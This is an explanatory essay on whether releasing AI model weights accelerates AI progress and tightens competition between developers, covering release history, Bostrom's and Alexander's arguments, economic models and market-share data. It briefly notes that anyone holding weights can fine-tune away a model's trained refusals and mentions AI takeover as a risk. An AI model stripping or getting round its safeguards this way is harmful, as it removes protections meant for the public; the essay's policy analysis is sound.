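# Does publishing AI model weights speed up AI development and widen the race?

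## The claim, its parts and the terms it uses

Some companies that build large AI models publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Much of the dispute over this choice concerns misuse by criminals or hostile states, but a separate dispute concerns pace and competition. Some people think publishing weights brings advanced AI sooner, because it helps everyone's research, and intensifies the race, because more developers can compete. Others reply that free models make racing less profitable, or that openness calms rivals by letting them see how their progress compares. A race here means a contest in which developers gain from being first and may give up safety or caution for speed.

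### What weights are, and what they are good for

A language model predicts what text comes next, and its weights determine the prediction. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions, using enormous amounts of text. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), describes weights as the result of a very resource-intensive process. Anyone who downloads the weights gets that result without paying for the training.

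An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data or the full training code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, or not at all. "Open source" is a stricter term, which in science and software normally means that the code, data and methods are public too. Few open-weight models meet that standard.

Someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor them or cut them off. They can inspect the model by studying its weights and what happens inside it as it runs. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that this takes far less computing power than the original training. They can also distil it, which means training a second model on its outputs. RedMonk's *How to Think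 About Open Weight Models*, an industry analyst's overview from September 2026, describes one model putting millions of questions to another and learning from the answers. Distillation does not strictly require weights, since a paying customer of a closed model can also collect its answers. But the developer of a closed model can forbid this in its terms of service and block the customer's account, while a developer that has published its weights cannot take them back.

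Someone who has only the weights cannot rebuild the model. That would take the training data and code, and developers seldom release both. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, is typical. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry records that the company documented only the size and languages of the pretraining data, which was 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of Chinese and English. A researcher can therefore extend R1, but cannot check how its data shaped it or train a variant from scratch on slightly different data. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs the institute, says that publishing weights alone is "open distribution" and does not make a model open.

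Computing power is the other limit, and the amount needed varies greatly between models. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop has. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, by contrast has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), and Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running it on linked clusters of 64 or more AI chips. A small university group could store K3 on a cheap hard drive but lack the hardware to run it. Training a successor takes far more hardware still.

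Licences matter less than these physical limits, though they do matter to companies. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. RedMonk describes the K3 licence as more restrictive. Licences may also be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work although the licence prohibited it.

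### Release practice since 2019

Early models often came with their weights as a matter of course. RedMonk gives the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012 and OpenAI's GPT-1 in June 2018 as examples. The releases that come up most often in the later debate are these:

- In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four stages, from a version with 124 million parameters in February to the full 1.5 billion on November 5, the date of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).
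- In February 2023 Meta offered its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and on March 3, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted a copy on the 4chan forum for anyone to download.
- On January 20, 2025 DeepSeek (2025) released R1's weights together with a technical report, under a licence that allows commercial use and distillation.
- On August 5, 2025 OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
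- Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, as Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported, and published the weights and a technical report on July 27, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

### Four kinds of publication

"Openness" covers several things that a developer can release separately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), describes it as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree. Four kinds of publication are relevant to the speed of AI development and to competition: the weights, the methods (papers, code and training recipes), the training data, and information about capabilities (what a model can do and what its developer expects to achieve next).

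Methods can spread without weights, as happened with GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper on the model in February 2019 but held back the largest version. Six months later, with that version still unreleased, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Holding back the weights probably delayed other groups somewhat, but it did not stop them from replicating the model.

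DeepSeek released R1's weights and methods together, but not the data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training pipeline. The team started by collecting a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and a reward signal strengthens the good ones. Next, it had the model generate many answers, kept the better ones and fine-tuned on those along with material unrelated to reasoning. Finally, it used reinforcement learning again to make the model more helpful and harmless. A rival could apply these methods to its own model without downloading R1.

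Information about capabilities can also spread without the weights. Moonshot published a long table of K3's test scores when it announced the model, eleven days before outsiders could download it, and acknowledged that K3 trailed the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Developers of closed models publish such scores too. Access to the weights lets outsiders run their own tests without the developer's permission.

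These differences matter when weighing evidence, because a competitor that catches up after a release may have used the weights, copied the recipe, or simply learned that the result was possible. Landay observes that nearly every major architectural advance in modern AI, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), came out of published research. That is a good reason to publish methods, but it is little evidence about the effects of publishing weights. By openness, Bostrom mostly meant releasing source code and publishing ideas freely, and he was writing before large language models existed as products. His reasoning may well apply to weights too, but that would need to be shown.

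### Four links in the argument

The claim that published weights speed up AI development and tighten the race depends on four causal links. A person can accept some of them and reject others.

Publishing weights is said to speed up AI development partly by enabling more research. People who could never afford to train a large model can experiment on a published one, and CSET names academics and smaller companies as the main beneficiaries. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. But CSET cautions that many of these outsiders lack the data to fine-tune a model or the computing power to experiment at scale. Their research speeds up the leading developer only if that developer can use the results. Progress that one developer makes because of something another released is called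 a spillover.

Publishing weights can also widen the race by making it easier to enter. A newcomer that starts from someone else's weights can skip the most expensive stage of training. Bostrom made a similar point about code and algorithms. If everyone has the same ones, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the state of the art. Whether the added competition also speeds up development depends largely on how the leader responds.

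People disagree about whether open releases raise or lower investment in AI development. CSET lists as a risk that customers will use the free model instead of paying for a closed one, and that developers who lose revenue will invest less in expensive research. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same effect to argue for open releases. It supposes that a closed developer can charge only for the extra value its model has over the best free one, and concludes that better free models weaken the incentive to race or leave it unchanged. Commenters on the post disagreed. One imagined a developer who would like AI to slow down but also wants to own the best open model, and so rushes out a new one when a rival publishes something good. Another suggested that a government that had thought itself too far behind might catch up by studying an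 open release, and then decide that a large programme of its own was worth the money. Lost profits would matter much less to a government than to a company.

The last link is information, because a release shows rivals roughly how far its developer has got. Some people expect this to calm a race, since a developer that can see it is well ahead can take the time to be careful, and one that can see it is hopelessly behind has little to gain by cutting corners. But two developers that discover they are level could just as easily both speed up. Bostrom wrote that openness about capabilities helps society prepare but could, in some models, make racing worse. A release also doesn't directly show any stronger model its developer has kept back.

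### Two outcomes that people confuse

All four links relate to two quantities. The first is the date when the frontier, the highest capability any developer has reached, gets to a given level. The frontier includes models that nobody outside the company has seen. Estimates of such dates are called timelines, and a typical one is for when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. The second quantity is the distance between the leader and everyone else.

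People confuse the speed of AI development with a race. One commenter on the LessWrong post said that those who talk about "race dynamics" often mean the speed of progress. Speed is also poor evidence of a race. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that AI is not clearly an "arms race" even though many people are building it very fast, because going fast may not serve their own interests. It compares them to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

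The distance between the leading developer and its rivals matters because the leader can use that time to stop and work on safety. Bostrom gives the case of a safety measure that takes six more months to design and test once the rest of the system works. A developer a year ahead could stop for those six months and still be first, but one only three months ahead could not unless its rivals stopped too. A leader's margin is how long it could stop and still be ahead of its nearest rival.

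A made-up example shows how the date and the margin can change independently. Developers A, B and C are all working towards the same target level of capability. A and B keep their models closed, while C publishes the weights of each model as soon as it is finished. In 2028 C releases a middling model. The table gives the month in which each developer reaches the target level if C had kept that model closed, and under three different assumptions about the release's effect.

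| Effect of C's release in 2028 | A | B | C | A's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Jan 2030 | Jan 2031 | Jan 2032 | 12 months |
| B builds on C's weights and saves six months | Jan 2030 | Jul 2030 | Jan 2032 | 6 months |
| Outside researchers use the weights to find a better training method, and all three adopt it | Jul 2029 | Jul 2030 | Jul 2031 | 12 months |
| A loses customers to the free model and cuts its spending | Jul 2030 | Jan 2031 | Jan 2032 | 6 months |

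If B builds on C's weights, the frontier reaches the target level when it would have without the release, but A's margin is halved. If everyone adopts a better method, the frontier reaches the target six months sooner and A's margin is unchanged, although the rest of the world has less time to prepare. If A loses customers, the release delays the frontier by six months and halves A's margin, so a person who cares only about timelines should welcome it, while a person who cares only about the margin should not.

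A third measure, the lag, is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in the best open-weight one. It is easy to confuse with the margin. When B builds on C's weights, A's margin drops from 12 months to 6, but the lag stays at 24 months because A and C reach the capability when they would have anyway. Someone who tracked only the best open model would therefore miss the change in A's margin.

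When a model is released, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise, so this counterfactual has to be estimated. That is hard for GPT-2, for example, because several groups could already build the model, and some version of it might have become public whatever OpenAI decided.

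## The argument that openness speeds AI and tightens the race

The argument began as a dispute over OpenAI's founding plans. OpenAI launched as a non-profit on December 11, 2015, and its founders promised to encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted many AIs because a single very powerful one would be too dangerous. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually and said everyone would be able to use it. When Levy asked whether that would empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that most people are good and that their many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor.

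Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that he was less afraid of Dr. Evil than of AI that nobody controls. He pictured a race between Dr. Good, who will test a system for as long as it takes to be confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so he wins if the two are otherwise equal. The hope is that the best researchers will see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download the unfinished work, skip the testing and switch it on. Alexander concluded that openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace. He said this depends on AI going from weak to superhuman very quickly (a "hard takeoff") and on control being difficult. He granted that if progress is slow and control is easy, sharing AI widely is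 a reasonable guard against one group monopolising it.

The post reached OpenAI's leaders. On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent it to Musk and asked for his counter-arguments, in an email that appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarized the objection fairly for Musk and conceded part of it. He wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

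### Whether openness speeds progress

Bostrom's 2017 paper contains the most careful version of the argument from that period. It treats the speed of AI development and the closeness of competition separately and gives them very different weight.

Bostrom distinguishes one developer's decision to be open from a general rule that pushes everyone towards openness, such as a change in patent law, a regulation or a strong professional custom. He argues that either would speed up AI in the short run, because copying code and ideas costs almost nothing and more people would use the best current techniques. The gain would be small because so much was already public.

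Over a longer period, a general rule of openness gives firms less reason to pay for research, because a firm that can't keep an idea to itself earns less from it. Economists have worried about this at least since Joseph Schumpeter in 1942. Bostrom lists several reasons why firms would go on investing anyway. A firm that does its own research is better at understanding and using other people's. Copying takes time, so whoever has the idea first gets a head start. Some firms can profit from something the idea makes more valuable, as when a software company gives away its program and sells technical support. Labs that let researchers publish can also hire better people, because researchers like to show how good they are. The rule would also prevent some duplicated work and patent disputes. Bostrom couldn't tell whether these benefits would outweigh the fall in research spending.

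If a single developer chooses openness, other firms can still profit from their own secrets, so they keep most of their reasons to invest. Bostrom guessed that openness would speed progress in this case, under two conditions. He assumed that the open developer would otherwise have spent the money it gives up on consumption that has no effect on technology. He also had in mind sharing theory and better research processes, not a product that competes directly with commercial ones. Without those conditions, the result can reverse. He cites a 2003 growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, for some parameter values, a philanthropist who gives innovations away slows growth because the gift crowds out a disproportionate amount of commercial innovation.

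Bostrom expected a marginal increase in openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development, though this is a judgement and he gives no estimate in months. He thought lost time would hurt safety work more than other work. Safety researchers already publish most of what they do, so more openness gives them little new, while people building more capable systems gain access to things that were secret. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many scattered contributors. On the other hand, almost one per cent of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today might value even a small speed-up if advanced AI would lengthen lives. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would care much more about whether AI goes well than about when it arrives, so Bostrom thought the closeness of the race would matter more to them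 than the date.

### Why a tighter race is dangerous

Shared algorithms bring the leading developers closer together. They also give small groups a better chance, which Bostrom illustrates with a simple model in a note. In the model, building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a team of *n* people who share everything, the probability of finding a given idea is *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all.

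Suppose a team of ten and a loner are each looking for five ideas, and the loner has roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding any particular idea in the time available. The team is about 13,000 times as likely to find all five. If the first four ideas are already public, the team is less than seven times as likely to find the last one. The loner is therefore worth worrying about only when the earlier ideas are public. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out computing power, which matters a great deal.

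It is harder for the leader to pause when it has more competitors and they are closer behind. Bostrom gives the example of a safety measure that takes six extra months and can't be done in advance because it depends on the details of the finished system. During those months, the developer has a working AI that it doesn't trust, while its close rivals continue. The leader might persuade a single close rival to wait too, but with many rivals, an agreement is harder to reach and at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each rival independently had a 90 per cent chance of waiting, two rivals would both wait 81 per cent of the time, but twenty would all wait only 12 per cent of the time.

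A tight race also discourages safety measures that make a system perform worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, or one whose abilities the developer has to curtail. Advance preparation doesn't help, since the handicap lasts as long as the safe version is in use. A developer with a large lead could accept the handicap for a while, and use the time to look for a safe design without it or to negotiate an agreement that stops anyone from running the unsafe kind. If a rival were just behind, the developer could lose the lead at once by accepting the handicap.

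Bostrom also doubted Altman's idea that many AIs would keep each other in check. AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw, and openness makes developers more likely to use the same code. He accepted that openness lowers the chance of a small group monopolising the benefits of AI, which he considered a real attraction. Overall, he still judged a closer race to be bad if the goal is to minimise the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

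A later forum post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, applied this reasoning to the actual companies. According to the post, DeepMind once had a comfortable lead and could have taken its time if it came close to something dangerous. Then OpenAI became a credible competitor, and by publishing its results made it easier for more competitors to appear. This argument doesn't separate the effect of OpenAI competing from the effect of it publishing. A secretive OpenAI with the same staff and money would also have competed with DeepMind. According to the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that if people were going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, so the wish to compete was there before the policy of openness. OpenAI's rise is therefore weak evidence about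 what publishing does.

### The case for openness, and how well it holds up

Bostrom thought that outsiders might contribute more to safety than to capability. Developers who overestimate what a system can do will find out when it fails, but they may not find out if they overestimate how safe it is, so sceptical outsiders are more useful on safety. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, since everybody shares the benefit and they have less to gain from the product. Openness could have the opposite effect at an unusually conscientious lab, because outside contributors would be less careful than its own staff. Bostrom noted that most labs will believe they are unusually conscientious, whether or not they are.

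Published weights probably serve this purpose better than published code did in 2017, because much safety research now consists of examining a trained model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that open weights let independent researchers study and stress-test AI systems directly. But a developer can also give selected researchers access without publishing the weights. Bostrom favoured involving outsiders in safety work where this wouldn't reveal too much else, so his argument supports giving researchers access more clearly than it supports publishing weights.

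He also suggested that openness could work as a promise to share. A developer that expects to benefit from advanced AI even if someone else builds it first has less reason to put speed ahead of safety and more reason to cooperate. Openness today might make sharing more likely later if openness becomes customary or if developers make commitments they can't easily abandon.

OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt this. Altman told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, but within a month Sutskever and Musk privately agreed to share less as AI came closer. OpenAI (2024) published that exchange to show that Musk had never understood the mission as a commitment to open-source AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). A developer can't take back weights it has published, but it can still choose not to publish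 those of its next model, which is the one that matters to a rival deciding whether to rush.

Bostrom also conceded that if advanced AI is still far off, openness now would not reduce the leader's margin in the final stage, when it matters. Anything a lab publishes now would have spread by then anyway. A lab could therefore benefit from being open at first and close later, which is close to what Sutskever had in mind. But Bostrom argued that a lab that keeps the option of closing can't also offer its openness as a credible promise to share. He added in a note that closing may be harder than opening, in which case a lab that starts out open gives up some flexibility.

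This defence weakens as advanced AI gets nearer. Someone can reasonably assume that this year's releases won't affect the final margin if they expect advanced AI in thirty years, but not if they expect it in two. However, weights go out of date, so a rival may have little use for a two-year-old model, whereas a good training method can stay useful through several generations of models.

### What changes when the release is a set of weights

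Bostrom was writing about openness in code and science. Shared algorithms narrow the gap between rivals because each can use them to build its next system. A set of weights is one finished system, so a rival that downloads it gets a working model but learns fairly little about how to make a better one. When the training method is published too, as it was with DeepSeek-R1, Bostrom's reasoning applies to the method, and would apply just as well if the weights had stayed private.

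Some people at the time tried to sort safe disclosures from dangerous ones. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) thought that developers could share papers and data fairly safely, since reconstructing a system from them is hard. She thought releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe, because anyone with enough computing power could run it and nobody could easily shut it down. She suggested publishing the code that specifies a system's goals and withholding the code that makes it good at achieving them. Developers who release open-weight models today often do nearly the reverse, publishing the runnable model and keeping the data secret.

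The rising cost of computing power has been an even bigger change. OpenAI's founders first planned to raise $100 million. In an early internal email that OpenAI has since published, the writer argued that AI was out of reach for lack of key ideas, and that massive clusters of computers were worth having but "play a less important role". In early 2017, by the company's own account, the founders realised that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power and billions of dollars a year.

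Alexander has since revised his objection for this reason. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, he writes that he and others opposed OpenAI's original plan because they didn't yet know about compute, training or scaling (the tendency of models to improve with more training data and computing power). They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, in which case anyone with an open-weight model could have been their own frontier lab. He says people can in fact use such a model but can't improve on it.

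Taken literally, that claim goes too far, because owning a strong model doesn't give a person the means to train its successor, which is what Dr. Amoral needed. Fine-tuning is cheap and improves a model at particular tasks, though, and a company with enough hardware can build on someone else's weights.

Bill Hibbard did notice this in 2016. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, he answered Alexander partly by arguing that only a few institutions would have the computing resources for the first human-level AI. He inferred that a sudden takeoff was unlikely, and that a careless developer would be conspicuous enough for governments to find and stop. He also expected a few large AIs to dominate and wanted openness mainly so that the public could see what their owners were doing with them.

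The revision weakens Alexander's old argument more than Bostrom's. Bostrom had named computing power as one thing that would stay unequal, although he described it as "fairly widely distributed", and he left open whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck. Expensive hardware keeps people working alone out of the race, but it doesn't give any of the companies and governments that can afford it a lead over the others. Those are the rivals that a leader who wants to stop for six months has to worry about. A published training method can still narrow the gap between them, and published weights do so to the extent that a well-funded rival builds on them or learns from them.

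A release of weights also doesn't fit comfortably into the case where Bostrom expected openness to speed progress. Although it is usually one developer's choice, which resembles that case, both of his conditions are in doubt. A company that loses revenue by giving a model away might otherwise have spent the money on research, and open-weight models often compete directly with commercial ones. Saint-Paul's crowding-out result is at least as relevant, but whether free models really reduce investment needs a separate argument.

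Open models could also undermine an agreement to pause that covered only closed developers. Alexander puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, and sees this gap as useful warning time for developers with well-controlled AI to prepare for a dangerous open model. Six months is also the length of the pause in Bostrom's example. If every leading closed developer stopped for that long and the developers of open models did not, the open models could catch up by the end, unless their developers had been relying on closed models for ideas or for outputs to distil. *It Is Untenable*, a forum post that criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario of how advanced AI might arrive, for leaving out open models, raises the related worry that open models may be much riskier in scenarios where AI development slows down.

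### Whether timelines are the real objection

When some people who worry about AI risk discussed weight releases on an internet forum, few opposed them on the grounds that they bring AGI closer. The person who raised the question said that, as far as they knew, Meta and xAI had revealed no interesting new insight into design or training by releasing the weights of Llama and Grok. Another participant agreed that those releases had done little harm in that way, but objected that misuse would matter more with much more capable models and that somebody would always run them without their safeguards. This person wanted any company releasing weights near the frontier to say in advance when it would stop. A third cared little about any recent release but objected strongly to the general policy of releasing weights, arguing that future models would be more capable and that the policy would defeat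 every plausible plan for keeping them safe.

One participant described an opposing view that some people hold, without endorsing it. On this view, if AGI is already close and mostly lacks "scaffolding" (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks), then letting thousands of people experiment cheaply could bring it noticeably nearer. Someone else cited the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose open release led to a burst of new techniques, and saw a milder version of the same effect in language models. A sceptic replied that what matters is the size of the effect. The sceptic thought that one much-discussed technique, merging several models into one, had added essentially nothing, and that people would have found the useful methods for building agents through paid access anyway. Two participants thought that releases had probably helped safety research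 more than capabilities research, one of them because safety researchers study finished models while capability researchers study how to train them.

A handful of forum users is a poor sample, but Alexander's account of the organisations is similar. He writes that most AI safety groups have stayed quietly neutral on open weights and that he knows of none that makes opposition central to its work, though he may not be up to date. A few have proposed policies that would rule out open-weight models as a side effect. He worries mainly about misuse, first for hacking and then for bioterrorism, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it to comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. He still opposes campaigning for a ban, because he expects governments to act after the first serious incident and would rather save political effort for the danger of AI takeover,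 which might come without warning.

One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Some thoughts on open-source AI* thinks that almost everyone wants great care with models that could design new weapons of mass destruction, and that people disagree about how many procedural constraints to lock in now. The thread proposes that if open models look likely to catch up with closed ones, developers should wait a fixed period before releasing weights. Defenders could use the model during that time to protect their systems. Rival developers would get the same weights afterwards, so the proposal addresses misuse much more than the race.

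## Economic models of whether free models weaken the incentive to invest

Free models take revenue from closed developers, but they may also make those developers' next models cheaper to train, or lead them to act sooner. Bostrom couldn't tell which effects were stronger for research in general. Since 2024, several people have studied the question for AI in particular, mostly with small mathematical models whose results depend on their assumptions. One group has also measured how quickly an AI model loses customers to its rivals.

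### Charging only for the difference

The simplest calculation comes from the 2024 forum post that argues for open releases. One company sells a closed model to *n* identical customers for *m* days. Spending *x* on training produces a model worth *f*(*x*) dollars a day to each customer, and spending more produces a more valuable one. The best open model cost *x* to train, and anyone can use it for nothing. If the company has spent *y* on a better model, each customer will pay up to the extra value, *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*), so the company's revenue is

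*n* · *m* · (*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)).

A better open model raises *f*(*x*) and so reduces revenue. But a company deciding whether to replace its model with a more expensive one, *z*, cares about the difference the upgrade makes:

*n* · *m* · (*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*)) − *n* · *m* · (*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)) = *n* · *m* · (*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*)).

The open model has dropped out, because it takes the same amount from the company whether or not it upgrades.

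Suppose a company sells to 1,000 customers for 100 days. Each customer values the open model at $6 a day, the company's current model at $10 and its upgrade at $15. The company earns $4 per customer per day from the current model, or $400,000 in total. It would earn $9 from the upgrade, or $900,000, so upgrading brings in an extra $500,000. If customers valued the open model at $8, the totals would be $200,000 and $700,000, and upgrading would still bring in an extra $500,000.

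The result changes if the open model is about to overtake the company's current one. Suppose everyone knows that an open model worth $11 a day will appear after day 50. A company that keeps its old model earns $200,000 in the first fifty days and nothing afterwards, since customers can then get something better for free. If it upgrades at once, it earns $450,000 in the first fifty days and $200,000 in the next fifty, when it can charge each customer only $4 a day. Upgrading therefore adds $450,000 to its revenue, $50,000 less than before. The gain is smaller because, for the last fifty days, the free model is worth a dollar a day more than the company's old one to each of the 1,000 customers, and the company can't charge for that dollar.

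This reasoning leads the post to favour open releases, but it leaves out anything the company might learn from the open developer. Suppose training the upgrade costs $480,000. With no new open model on the way, the company makes a $20,000 profit from upgrading and goes ahead. With one on the way, it would lose $30,000, so it doesn't upgrade. If the open developer's work also cuts the training cost by $60,000, the company makes a $30,000 profit. Any saving above $50,000, about a tenth of the training cost, makes upgrading more profitable than it would have been without the new open model. The post lists this effect among the things its calculation omits.

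However, a company that upgrades on day 1 can save money by using published methods or an earlier open model, but not by learning from weights released on day 50. If it waits for those weights, the upgrade brings in only $200,000, and the saving would have to exceed $280,000 for the upgrade to be profitable. Even then, the better model would come out fifty days later than it could have.

A newcomer's decision is different because it has no old model to compare with. It would earn $900,000 by building the $15 model when the best open model is worth $6, but only $400,000 if the best open model is worth $11 from the start. A $480,000 training run would therefore be profitable only in the first case. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more elaborate theory. In that theory, both small and large firms may find it profitable to develop new language models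 while the open ones are mediocre, but once good open models exist, only larger firms are likely to. This counts against the idea that published weights bring more competitors into the race, at least for competitors that train models from scratch.

The calculation also assumes a single closed company. Two companies with equally good models would undercut each other until neither earned much, which would discourage investment further. The post's author thinks real companies avoid this by being good at different things, such as programming, so that each has a small monopoly. Modelling a single company is reasonable if those specialities last, but it leaves out most of what people mean by a race.

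### Governments, founders and cautious labs

Several commenters on the post objected that competitors in a race may want something other than revenue. The clearest case is a government that catches up by studying an open release and then decides to compete. One commenter suggested that such a government may expect that whichever country first gets a fixed distance ahead will win any economic or military contest that follows. Someone replied, correctly, that a trailing company could also learn from an open release. But a government doesn't have to sell its model, so in the example above it would get the $60,000 saving without the $50,000 loss.

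This is probably the strongest objection. It means the same release could weaken a race between companies and strengthen one between states. The objection holds only if the government's researchers learn something from the release that they couldn't have learned from papers or from paying for access to a closed model.

Another commenter pointed out that successful founders tend to believe strongly in their own chances. News that profits will be scarce may take a long time to slow them down, and in the meantime they speed up to stay ahead of the free model. This objection is about when founders slow down, but even an overconfident founder needs investors, who can lose patience first.

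A third objection concerns a lab that wants to make money but would rather not push the frontier forward much. It aims to be slightly better than the best open model, so when the open model improves, the lab releases a stronger model than it otherwise would have. The post's author replied that this needn't change the result. If the lab's reluctance grows in proportion to its lead over the open model, it offsets a fixed fraction of the revenue, which is also proportional to the lead. The objection works only if reluctance grows faster than the lead, or if something else breaks this proportionality.

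For example, suppose the lab gains *b* for each unit of lead *L* but counts the harm as *c* times the square of the lead. It then chooses *L* to maximize *bL* − *cL*², which gives *L* = *b*/(2*c*). This lead doesn't depend on the quality of the open model, so whenever the open model improves, the lab offers a closed model that is better by the same amount. This advances the frontier if the lab has to train a new model to keep its lead, but if it was already holding back a stronger one, customers only get that model sooner.

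### Level rivals and distant ones

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages innovation. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and four co-authors, gave an influential answer. In their theory, firms improve their products one step at a time, and the effect of competition on a firm's innovation depends on whether the firm is level with its rival or behind it.

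An example with made-up profits shows why. Suppose two evenly matched companies each make $40 million a year, while a company that gets ahead makes $100 million and one that falls behind makes nothing. Getting ahead of an evenly matched rival is then worth $60 million, and catching up from behind is worth $40 million. If fiercer competition leads evenly matched companies to undercut each other until each makes only $10 million, while a clear leader still makes $100 million, getting ahead becomes worth $90 million and catching up only $10 million. Evenly matched companies therefore have more reason to invest than before, while a company that is behind has less.

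A free model raises the incentive to invest only if it does more harm to companies that stop improving their models than to companies that pull ahead. In the forum post's calculation it harms both equally, so the incentive never rises. It might do more harm to companies that stop improving if some customers will pay a lot for the best model and treat all the others as interchangeable. The leader could then keep charging those customers almost as much, while every other company had to compete with a free product.

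A release can also help a company that was far behind catch up with the leader, which gives both more reason to try to get ahead. But a company that stays behind may give up, because it now has to compete with a free model as well. Under this theory, a release could therefore intensify competition at the top while reducing the number of companies that try to compete there.

### How quickly a model loses customers

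Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how this competition affects a model's owner. They used OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major AI company and can switch between them by changing one line of text. They reconstructed the weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, largely from archived web pages. They combined these sales with test results to place the models on a single capability scale, where one unit is one standard deviation across the models on sale. A version's weights never change, so it falls behind mainly because better models are released.

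The typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, counting from its fourth week on sale to give customers time to adopt it. It lost three quarters within twenty weeks and about 96 per cent within a year. Newer versions from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how the calculation treats customers' loyalty to a developer. Price cuts had almost no effect. A frontier version's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play, but it didn't decline in translation.

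Although their share collapsed, frontier versions still on sale after a year earned only about 8 per cent less in dollars than at the start, because the marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest AI companies' revenue, their revenue would have fallen by between 67 and 78 per cent. OpenRouter's customers also find it unusually easy to switch. Large businesses with negotiated contracts are missing from the data and probably change models more slowly.

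Most of this is general competition, much of it from closed models. To isolate the effect of open models, Zhang and colleagues asked how quickly a closed developer would lose market share if every closed developer stopped improving its models and only the free alternative kept getting better. Their formula multiplies three numbers: how strongly customers respond to capability (2.74), the alternative's market share (0.19) and the yearly growth in capability (1.03 standard deviations). The result is about 0.53 log points a year, so the developer would lose roughly 41 per cent of its share each year.

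Between February 2024 and May 2026, the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. Using the smaller gap in the demand formula raises the open-weight alternative's market share from 19 to 39 per cent, and the pressure on closed developers from 0.53 to 1.09 log points a year. At the higher rate, closed developers would lose about 66 per cent of their share each year.

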